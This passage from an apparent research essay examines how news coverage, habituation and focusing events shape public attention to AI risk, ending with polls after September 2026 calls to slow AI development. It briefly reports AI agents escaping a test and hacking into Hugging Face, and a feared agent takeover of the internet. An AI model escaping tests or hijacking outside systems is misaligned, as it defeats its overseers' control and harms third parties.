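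The public's response is the hardest step to document. The new police rules are on record, but they don't show how many readers became more worried about facial recognition, and officials can react to bad publicity before the public does. Kasperson and colleagues said they were not offering a fully developed theory. Their framework is a useful list of things to examine after an event, but it doesn't predict which of two wrongful arrests will become national news.

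Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran experiments on how information about a hazard changes as it passes from person to person. They gave people balanced information and had each person write a message for the next in a chain. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially for hazards that people dread. Showing people the original information again did little to correct this. A newspaper's warning about AI may therefore become more frightening as people pass it on.

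Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026), in *The guarded engagement loop*, suggest that people who have heard a lot about the risks of chatbots share less with them and give up sooner, get worse answers as a result, and take those answers as proof that the technology is unreliable. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and report no data.

### Which stories run, and which get clicks

McCombs and Shaw noted that a newspaper used only about 15% of the material available on a given day. They also found that the news outlets they studied largely agreed on the major stories, and attributed this to shared professional norms and reliance on the same news agencies. Editors favour events that are sudden, surprising, harmful, easy to understand or connected with famous people, qualities that researchers call news values. A pregnant woman's wrongful arrest has several of these qualities. A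 hiring program that slightly lowers the scores of thousands of applicants has almost none, even if it does more harm in total, because it doesn't happen on a particular day.

Readers' clicks also influence what they see. The best evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that specialised in viral stories and routinely tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines shown more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

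These changes are relative to a very low click rate. On average, people clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word raises the number of clicks per 10,000 views from about 139 to 142. That effect is far too small to explain why one subject dominates the news and another disappears, though an editor with millions of readers would still want the extra clicks. Upworthy's own headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

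Robertson and colleagues also found that words associated with sadness brought more clicks, while words associated with fear brought slightly fewer. This is some evidence against the assumption that a headline about AI killing everyone is ideal clickbait. Upworthy assigned readers to headlines at random, but its editors chose the words, so a headline containing "awful" may have differed from the alternatives in other ways. Few of the stories were probably about AI, and a site known for uplifting stories may have attracted unusual readers.

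### What AI coverage contains

People often complain that talk about AI is mostly about doom. PC Gamer quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objecting that "90% of the messaging" is about the end of the world and pessimism. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative industries, says that news coverage often skips practical concerns such as privacy and copyright and goes straight to extinction or mass unemployment. Nobody has counted the messages in general that Huang was describing, but several researchers have counted news articles.

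News coverage of AI risk has grown. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched the *Wall Street Journal* for articles that contained at least one term for AI and at least one for risk. Their share of the paper rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. An article can meet this test without being mainly about the dangers of AI, and one business newspaper does not represent the whole press. Shen matched the recurring topics to four of seven categories of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social, economic or environmental harm. No topic matched the category for failures of AI systems, which includes loss of control.

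Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to classify the tone of articles published by 12 English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. In North America, an estimated 33% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. The same North American outlets were more negative in their other articles, at 41%, so the 33% figure alone does not show that their journalists are unusually alarmed about AI. The comparison articles are not a random sample of the news, because they all came from a search for "AI", but nothing in these results suggests that the press singles out AI for bad news.

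North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. Controlling for their generally negative tone reduced the gap to 5 points, so most of the difference was associated with that tone. Articles that linked AI to politics, law or entertainment were the most negative, while those about healthcare, finance or computer chips were more positive.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most direct check on the complaint about doom in news coverage. It used a language model to find and classify the harms reported in 42,853 articles that mentioned AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 16,312 articles (38%) reported any harm, and an article could report several kinds.

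| Kind of harm | Share of articles that reported a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images and incitement to violence | 8.3% | 3.2% |
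| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 articles that reported a harm (7%), and one in 36 overall. The language model made many mistakes, and Allaham and colleagues kept only the categories in which it identified at least 70% of the cases that human readers had found. Even if it missed 30% of the existential cases and all the cases it counted were correct, the share among articles that reported a harm would rise only to about 10%. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had listed, often because of paywalls, so free outlets are probably overrepresented. Still, the error would have to be very large for most articles that reported a harm to have mentioned existential risk.

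Doom therefore did not dominate the news in the period these researchers counted, at least by number of articles. But counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph in the business section, and stories about extinction may be more likely to make the front page. A reader may also remember one headline about the end of humanity better than ten about copyright. The counts end in 2024, before warnings like those in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that AI could soon destroy humanity.

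An outlet's politics affects which AI harms it covers. In the 27-country sample, existential risk featured in 9.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those in left-leaning outlets. In the American part of their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that 43% of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI harms dealt with misuse, often an alleged plot to make AI "woke". Only 26% dealt with social, economic and environmental harm, compared with 37% in left-leaning outlets.

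### Whom reporters quote

The evidence on sources is older. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of articles in a 2018 study of British news coverage of AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. The institute's summary of the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, adds that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. This was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Researchers in Canada found much the same, and concluded that journalists there covered AI more as business than as science, according to Nieman Lab.

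These figures predate ChatGPT, and the balance may have shifted as the news began to cover lawsuits, regulators and grieving parents. If it has not shifted much, most of the AI news people see is about something a company has launched. Such coverage makes AI salient without presenting it as a problem, so it could grow every year and still give readers little reason to name AI when a pollster asks what is wrong with the country.

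### Whether coverage leads or follows

Coverage and public priorities may match because coverage changes what people think is important, because editors cover what people already care about, or because events drive both. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlation could not show which explanation was right, but they argued for the first. Voters had almost no way to follow the campaign except through the news. Journalists and their readers also usually differ sharply on what is interesting, so editors catering to demand would not have produced such a close match.

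The first argument is stronger for some issues than others. In 1968 a voter in Chapel Hill could see for herself whether her street was safe, but she could learn about the war in Vietnam only from other people. AI risks differ in the same way. A translator who has lost half her clients knows from experience that AI affects jobs, whereas almost everything the public knows about AI agents escaping their operators' control comes from the news.

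There is also evidence that journalists follow their audiences. A report for Britain's safety regulator (HSE, 2001) criticises the social amplification framework partly on these grounds. It says that news organisations try to reflect public concerns and that people weigh the news against their own experience.

Researchers can separate the three explanations partly by looking at timing. If coverage leads, the amount of coverage this month should predict public priorities next month, even after allowing for priorities this month. If editors follow the public, priorities should predict later coverage better than coverage predicts later priorities. To allow for events, researchers add a direct measure of the problem, such as the crime rate or the number of soldiers at war. Ray Funkhouser compared coverage in news magazines with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem across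 the 1960s and found a correlation of 0.78. Coverage of Vietnam peaked well before the number of American troops there did, so coverage did not simply track events. Michael MacKuen later followed several issues over two decades, and Iyengar and colleagues report that he too found public concern rising and falling with coverage.

Timing still cannot rule out every other explanation. A riot may reach the newspapers the next morning but itself change opinion gradually over a month, which would make the coverage appear to have caused all of the change. Experiments avoid this problem. Iyengar and colleagues' viewers all lived through the same week, but their answers differed depending on which version of the news they watched. However, the researchers also ensured that everyone watched, which is not true of ordinary news.

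Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White came closer to normal conditions in an experiment published in 2017. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. In the weeks with stories, Twitter posts about the broader policy area increased by a total of about 63% of a normal day's volume, or an average of 9% a day over the week. Because the timing was random, neither events nor existing interest can explain the increase. The result shows that coverage increased attention to these policy areas, but not whether people gave them higher priority.

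No comparable experiment has varied the amount of AI news, and the trends are hard to interpret. Between 2021 and 2026, coverage of AI grew, Americans became more negative about it, and AI systems became far more capable and widely used. Any of these could have contributed to the others. The jump in searches for "AI regulation" in late August 2025 is more informative because the event and the coverage happened at different times. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide, died that April. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, and news outlets reported it within hours. Hardly anyone knew about his death in April, so the public could not respond to it then.

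## New warnings and the fading of attention

Searches for "AI regulation" jumped after the Raine lawsuit, but attention to other issues has usually fallen within weeks or months of a peak. Concern about those issues has often lasted longer, and some surges of attention have led to laws and agencies that still operate decades later. Two recent surges in attention to AI, in August 2025 and September 2026, can be compared with that record.

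### Why repetition dulls attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening, as when someone who moves next to a railway line learns to sleep through the trains. In 1966 Richard Thompson and William Spencer reviewed experiments on it, mostly with animals. They found that the response fades faster when the repetitions come close together, and that it recovers after a pause and often when something different happens. By analogy, a tenth open letter about AI and extinction should get less notice than the first, and might get more after a quiet year. The analogy is loose because most of those experiments studied simple reflexes, while people understand what they read.

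A better explanation for fading attention to news may be that a repeated warning contains little new information. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi defined surprise as how much something new changes an observer's beliefs. They used this definition to predict where people would look while watching video clips, and 72% of shifts in gaze went to places more surprising than average.

The same idea explains why repeated warnings lose their effect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that most AI researchers are seriously worried about their own work, and that a public resignation is four times as likely if they are. After one resignation, she should raise her estimate to 80%. A second should raise it to 94% and a third to 98%. Each resignation changes her estimate less than the one before, even though all three are equally good evidence. If the second researcher resigned only because the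 first did, his resignation should change her estimate even less. A warning can regain her attention if she could not have predicted it, for instance because it comes from someone who used to dismiss the danger.

Attention to a single item online fades quickly. Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman studied Digg, a website where users voted for news stories, and reported in 2007 that a story's novelty had a half-life of about an hour. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that a popular Twitter hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Attention to a broader issue can last much longer than attention to a single story or hashtag if new stories about the issue keep appearing.

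Repeating a message can make it more convincing even as it becomes less interesting. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a persuasive message one, three or five times. Students agreed most after hearing it three times, and those who heard it five times had begun to find it tedious and argue with it.

A more recent experiment is closer to how people encounter bad news. Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days. Afterwards, participants found wrongdoing they had repeatedly read about more believable but less unethical than new examples. A campaign that repeats a story about a harmful chatbot may therefore convince more people that it happened while making them less angry about it.

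### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described how the public gains and loses interest in a problem in a 1972 essay, "Up and Down with Ecology". The issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. **Before discovery.** The problem exists and alarms some specialists, but most people haven't noticed it.
2. **Alarm and enthusiasm.** Dramatic events make the public notice. People are frightened, but also confident that society can solve the problem fairly quickly without giving up much.
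3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others are bored. Usually another issue is entering the second stage by then.
5. **After the problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though the agencies and programmes that began in the second stage often continue. Downs expected such an issue to get more attention on average than it had before its discovery.

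Downs thought the cycle would apply to problems that meet three conditions: most people suffer much less from the problem than a minority does, a majority or a powerful few benefit from its causes, and the problem is not exciting enough to hold an audience. Biased hiring software meets all three. AI in general meets the third less well, because companies keep releasing more capable systems, which gives journalists something new to report. Existential risk does not meet the first, since it would harm everyone and has so far harmed nobody.

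Downs's main example was the environment, and public attention to it has largely followed the pattern he described. The first Earth Day, in April 1970, drew millions of Americans, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened that December. Today about 1% of Americans name the environment as the country's main problem, but the agency still exists. In 1985 Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood compared Gallup's answers about the most important problem with changes in federal agencies. They found that the federal government tended to create and reorganise agencies during or after the peak in public attention, and continued to do so after attention had fallen.

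Public attention to terrorism has occasionally revived after attacks. The share of Americans who named it as the country's main problem rose from less than 1% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 46% that October. It had fallen to 3% by early November 2015, then rose to 16% in December after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino.

The cycle is common but not universal. Dominique Brossard, James Shanahan and Katherine McComas compared coverage of climate change in the *New York Times* and *Le Monde* and found a clearer rise and fall in the American newspaper. How journalists work therefore seems to influence how long attention lasts. The theory is also hard to refute because it has five stages and no timetable, so almost any drop in interest can count as the fourth stage and any recovery as a revival.

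Some people in the AI industry think the public has already been through one such cycle. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and made a backlash inevitable. He blames the backlash on quasi-religious language and extreme demands, but in Downs's account interest would have fallen even if everyone had spoken carefully.

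Polls suggest that worry did not fall when attention did. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI in surveys from both 2023 and 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance in a poll of normal size, and it happened despite years in which few people searched for the subject.

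### Focusing events

In Downs's second stage, dramatic events bring a problem to public notice. The political scientist John Kingdon called these focusing events, and Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly so that he could study such events systematically. Under his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. The last condition matters because it leaves officials and industry no time to settle the issue quietly before the public hears of it.

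Birkland compared what happened in Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A disaster had more influence on policy when an organised group had proposals ready. Scientists and engineers pressed for research and better building standards after earthquakes. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so the debate after them was mostly about relief money.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the usual example of public attention helping to produce action. Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on an oil spill liability law when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Television soon showed pictures of oil-covered birds, environmental groups already knew what they wanted, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

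Most disasters change much less. In 2021 Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared natural disasters with national policies for reducing disaster risk in 85 countries over eight years. Countries that had more disasters, or deadlier ones, generally did not improve their policies more than other countries did. The *Exxon Valdez* is famous partly because it was unusual, and people who choose examples of focusing events tend to choose those that led to change.

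AI incidents fit Birkland's definition imperfectly. An oil slick is visible from the air, but when an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's computers, the company usually knows first and may decide when to tell the public. Adam Raine's death became a focusing event only when his parents sued, four months later. For AI, the focusing event may therefore be a lawsuit, a leak or a resignation rather than the incident itself.

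### Searches in 2023 and 2025

The warnings of 2023 came from some of the best-known people in AI. The pause letter in March asked companies to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, and the extinction statement in May put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a danger to humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the extinction statement the most successful effort so far to get press attention for AI risk. But neither the statement nor the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, led many people to search for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" jumped only with the stories about suicides involving chatbots.

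The timing makes those stories the most likely cause of the jump. The return to school, when many students start writing essays, is a less likely cause because it would have produced a jump in earlier years too. But other AI stories ran in the same weeks. Reuters reported in mid-August that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children, and 44 American attorneys general then sent AI companies a letter about child safety. Searches for "AI regulation" could have risen because of any one of these stories, or because together they looked like a pattern.

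Novelty alone can't explain why the jump came in August 2025. Ten months earlier, a mother in Florida had sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Newspapers covered that case widely, but searches didn't jump. Perhaps the Raine case drew more searches because it involved ChatGPT, which far more people used and many parents had on their own phones. A second death also made it harder to dismiss the first as an isolated case.

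It is hard to tell from the search data how much interest lasted. Trippenbach and colleagues published in November 2025, so they could follow searches for at most about eleven weeks after the lawsuit. Search charts also usually set the peak at 100, which makes small lasting gains hard to see. Suppose 10 people a day in a city look up AI regulation before a story breaks, and 1,000 do at the peak. If the number then falls toward 20, with the excess over 20 halving every week, about 24 people a day will still be searching eight weeks after the peak. That is more than double the original number, but the chart would show a rise only from 1 to 2.

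Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation, and suggest tracking campaign groups' membership and the donations they receive. Participants in their focus groups repeatedly mentioned Setzer and Raine as examples of the worst that could happen, which is some evidence that the stories stayed in people's minds.

Policy also changed after August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September, and in October California's governor signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. The stories can't fully explain the law, since a state senator had introduced the bill in January. As with oil spills, someone had a proposal ready when the public began to pay attention. Trippenbach and colleagues hope such laws will lead to wider ones, such as compulsory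 safety tests and independent audits, but warn that legislators may stop at age limits.

The 2023 warnings suggest that policy can change without much public search interest. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute within months of the extinction statement, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, although hardly anyone was searching for "AI extinction". The attention of a few ministers and officials was apparently enough to get a small institute founded. Such gains can be fragile without wider support. The British institute survives under another name, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

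### The warnings of September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents got out of control. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into the company Hugging Face. The companies also became more open about wanting to go slower. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model because of concerns about cyberattacks.

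Then the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 9 September that Coxon accused Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible company. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he had worked at OpenAI and was leaving the industry.

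Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet by hijacking the computers connected to it.

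Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
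3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, agreed with him the same day, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. By 14 September, Ruwitch and Martínez (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, described the industry's leaders as apparently ready to slow development.

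Anyone who had followed AI already knew that these men were worried, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 extinction statement and Musk had signed the pause letter. It was more surprising that Amodei, the head of a leading company, now wanted the industry to slow down. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous systems from the weak ones they had. Such a change of mind should get more attention than another statement from a lifelong critic. It should have less effect on readers who suspect a commercial motive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

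Amodei's essay also has some of the optimism of Downs's second stage. He argues that a coordinated slowdown could give safety research an extra year or two without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. If he is right, the public may never have to face the unpleasant discovery of Downs's third stage, that solving the problem requires large sacrifices. Otherwise, support for a slowdown could shrink as those sacrifices become clear.

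### What the September polls measured

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that this was the week the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness". He published it on the day of the essay, before anyone could have polled the public about it, but polls over the next two weeks partly support his claim.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, taken from 17 to 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In 2009 the political scientist Markus Prior compared surveys with television ratings and found that self-reports put the audience for network news at about three times its actual size on average. The true figure for September may therefore be lower than 69%, but it was probably still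 large for a story about technology policy.

The poll found much less change in opinion. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question began in March. Reuters gives a margin of error of 3 points, which might suggest that a 3-point rise is just big enough to count. But that margin applies to a single percentage. A change between two polls contains the error of both, and if the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change is

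√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If nothing had changed, a difference of 3 points or more in either direction would occur in about one pair of polls in six. A larger sample in August would reduce the error, but even if Ipsos had interviewed every adult in the country that month, the rise would only equal September's margin of error. To detect a 3-point rise reliably, a pollster needs about 4,000 people in each poll.

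The record high adds little evidence of a real change. If Ipsos asked the question monthly from March, it had seven readings by September, and even with no real change the latest would be the highest one time in seven.

Opinion may still have changed. The best single estimate is still a rise of 3 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations, which is slightly less than the 0.11 difference between stories about individual victims and statistics in the Ward experiment. Most polls would not detect a real effect of that size. But the warnings clearly did not produce a large, immediate change on this question, even though half of the respondents were unsure or gave no answer and so could have moved to a definite one.

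People were much more decided about what should happen next. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When asked to choose, 73% thought it more important for the country to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports similar views from its own September poll. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% said it was too slow.

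All these answers are consistent with Amodei's proposal, but they can't show that he persuaded anyone. Large majorities of Americans wanted stricter rules for AI long before September, and a pollster who first asks about a slowdown after a famous call for one has no earlier results for comparison.

YouGov did report rising worry about AI in the United States and Britain. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the same week as several of the warnings. This fits the small increase that Ipsos recorded. However, worry about AI had been growing for years in both countries, so a further rise in September could be part of the same trend.

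| What the poll measured | September 2026 | Earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: followed news of the calls for a slowdown (Reuters) | 69% | none |
| Opinion: AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters) | 39% | 36% in August |
| Opinion: AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 64% | none |
| Priority: technology is the country's main problem (Gallup) | 1% | 1% in August |

Gallup's figure suggests that the warnings did little to make AI a priority, but the evidence is weak. Gallup usually interviews people in the first half of the month, so many respondents may have answered before Amodei published his essay. And in a poll of 1,200, a real rise from 1% to 1.5% would mean only six more people, too few to distinguish from chance.

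The new polls also show that concern about AI now differs by party. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In 2023, liberals and conservatives had been about equally likely to worry about the end of humanity. Partisanship could keep the issue in the news, since parties fight over issues that divide them, but it would also make new warnings less persuasive to the other side. For now, the parties have not fully taken up the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party.

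### Separating causes

Even a large rise in concern in September would have been hard to attribute to any one warning. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, the support from his rivals and an angry response in Congress all came within about a week. The August readings are also a poor baseline, because the companies had disclosed some of the summer's incidents by then. If those incidents had already alarmed people, comparing August with September would understate the effect of the whole series of events.

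The midterm election made it even harder to isolate the effect of the warnings. Candidates were already arguing about data centers, and although AI was far from the top of voters' concerns, a campaign exposes people to political messages they would not otherwise see. An increase in worry could therefore have come from a candidate's speech about electricity bills. But the election, the cost of living and the war in Iran also competed with AI for news coverage, so the same warnings might have had more effect in a month with less news.

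Political scientists partly solve this problem by using surveys that were already under way when an event happened. If interviews ran from 1 to 20 September, researchers could compare people who answered just before 12 September with those who answered just after. The economy and the campaign would have been nearly the same for both groups. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and people who respond to a survey quickly often differ from those who need several reminders. Even if the groups were alike, it would be hard to separate the effects of the reports of Coxon's resignation from those of the essay, because they came only three days apart.

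### Whether the attention lasted

Pollsters would need to repeat their September questions over the following months to find out whether attention lasted. The October polls by AP-NORC and Ipsos can't show this because their questions covered different topics. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that Britons worry especially about privacy and trust, though half of them use AI every week. These worries are about everyday products, so they give little indication of whether anyone still had Amodei's essay in mind.

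The warnings had more visible lasting effects inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now had access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). That month, Amodei also proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Peters and Hogwood found a similar pattern in government, where organisations kept changing after public attention had peaked. But the companies' arrangements with outside evaluators are voluntary, and companies can end them more easily than Congress can abolish an agency.

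Amodei's warning also has a deadline. He expressed a worry, not a firm prediction, but many readers will remember only that rogue agents might take over the internet between March and September 2027. If nothing like that happens, people may be more sceptical of the next such warning, even if companies prevented a takeover by taking the precautions he asked for.

Research on tornado warnings gives some idea of the harm false alarms might do. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Later surveys have given mixed results on whether people in such places are less likely to take shelter. Tornado forecasters learn within an hour or so whether a warning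 was right, and they issue enough warnings to calculate an error rate, which nobody can do for warnings about an AI takeover.

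## Whether one AI worry crowds out another

Most of the warnings of September 2026 were about AI agents escaping human control. Since 2023, critics have objected that such warnings do harm by drawing attention away from what AI already does to people. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of human extinction from AI reduces concern about present harms. It resembles an older idea, the finite pool of worry, which holds that people can only worry so much, so more worry about one risk leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber used this idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

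The distraction hypothesis has at least three versions, and each needs different evidence:

1. People who hear about extinction become less concerned about present harms.
2. Stories about extinction take up news space that stories about present harms would have filled.
3. Politicians, regulators and donors spend time and money on preventing extinction that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.

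The third could be true even if the first is false. For example, a voter may be as angry about deepfakes as ever while her parliament's only AI bill of the year addresses rogue agents.

### What the critics argued

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter, which had cited their research, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as ways to tell real media from synthetic, but objected that hype "steers the discourse" towards imagined "powerful digital minds" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with it, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

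Others soon made similar arguments. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* said that focusing on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to the people AI affects today. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) answered the extinction statement by arguing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threats.

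The best-known statement of the case is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main arguments. First, talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. Second, such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

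Both arguments are about governments, investors and who gets invited to meetings, so they belong mainly to the third version of the hypothesis. They could hold even if ordinary readers stayed just as worried about bias. Many critics also think the risk of extinction is negligible. If they are right, time spent on it is wasted even if nobody would have spent that time on present harms, so part of the dispute about distraction is about how big the risk is.

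Arvind Narayanan, one of the three who answered the extinction statement, said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction, both in individual opinion and in policy. In his view, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate. Emily Bender, who signed the reply to the pause letter, was still making the distraction argument in May 2026. She told the BBC that AI companies were "saying 'look over here'" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

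### Climate worry in a pandemic, a war and a recession

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test of whether people have a finite pool of worry, because it gave them a major new worry within weeks. If they do, their worry about climate change should have fallen.

Concern about climate change hardly fell in Britain during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. It fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale (0.09 SD) on the fourth, which asked about the respondent's own family. More respondents chose climate change (55%) than COVID-19 (33%) as the bigger future threat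 to the world. Climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys could have raised concern and hidden a larger fall, although people who had heard about these events did not become more concerned than others.

Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell during the pandemic. The share of British tweets that contained the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. About 1.5% of tweets contained "covid", and if those had displaced all other subjects equally, the climate share would have fallen only to 0.143%. Either the pandemic took attention mostly from other serious news, or lockdown stopped the marches and summits that people would have tweeted about.

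In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. This is some of the best evidence against the hypothesis, and Weber, who had made the hypothesis popular, helped to produce it. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to rise too.

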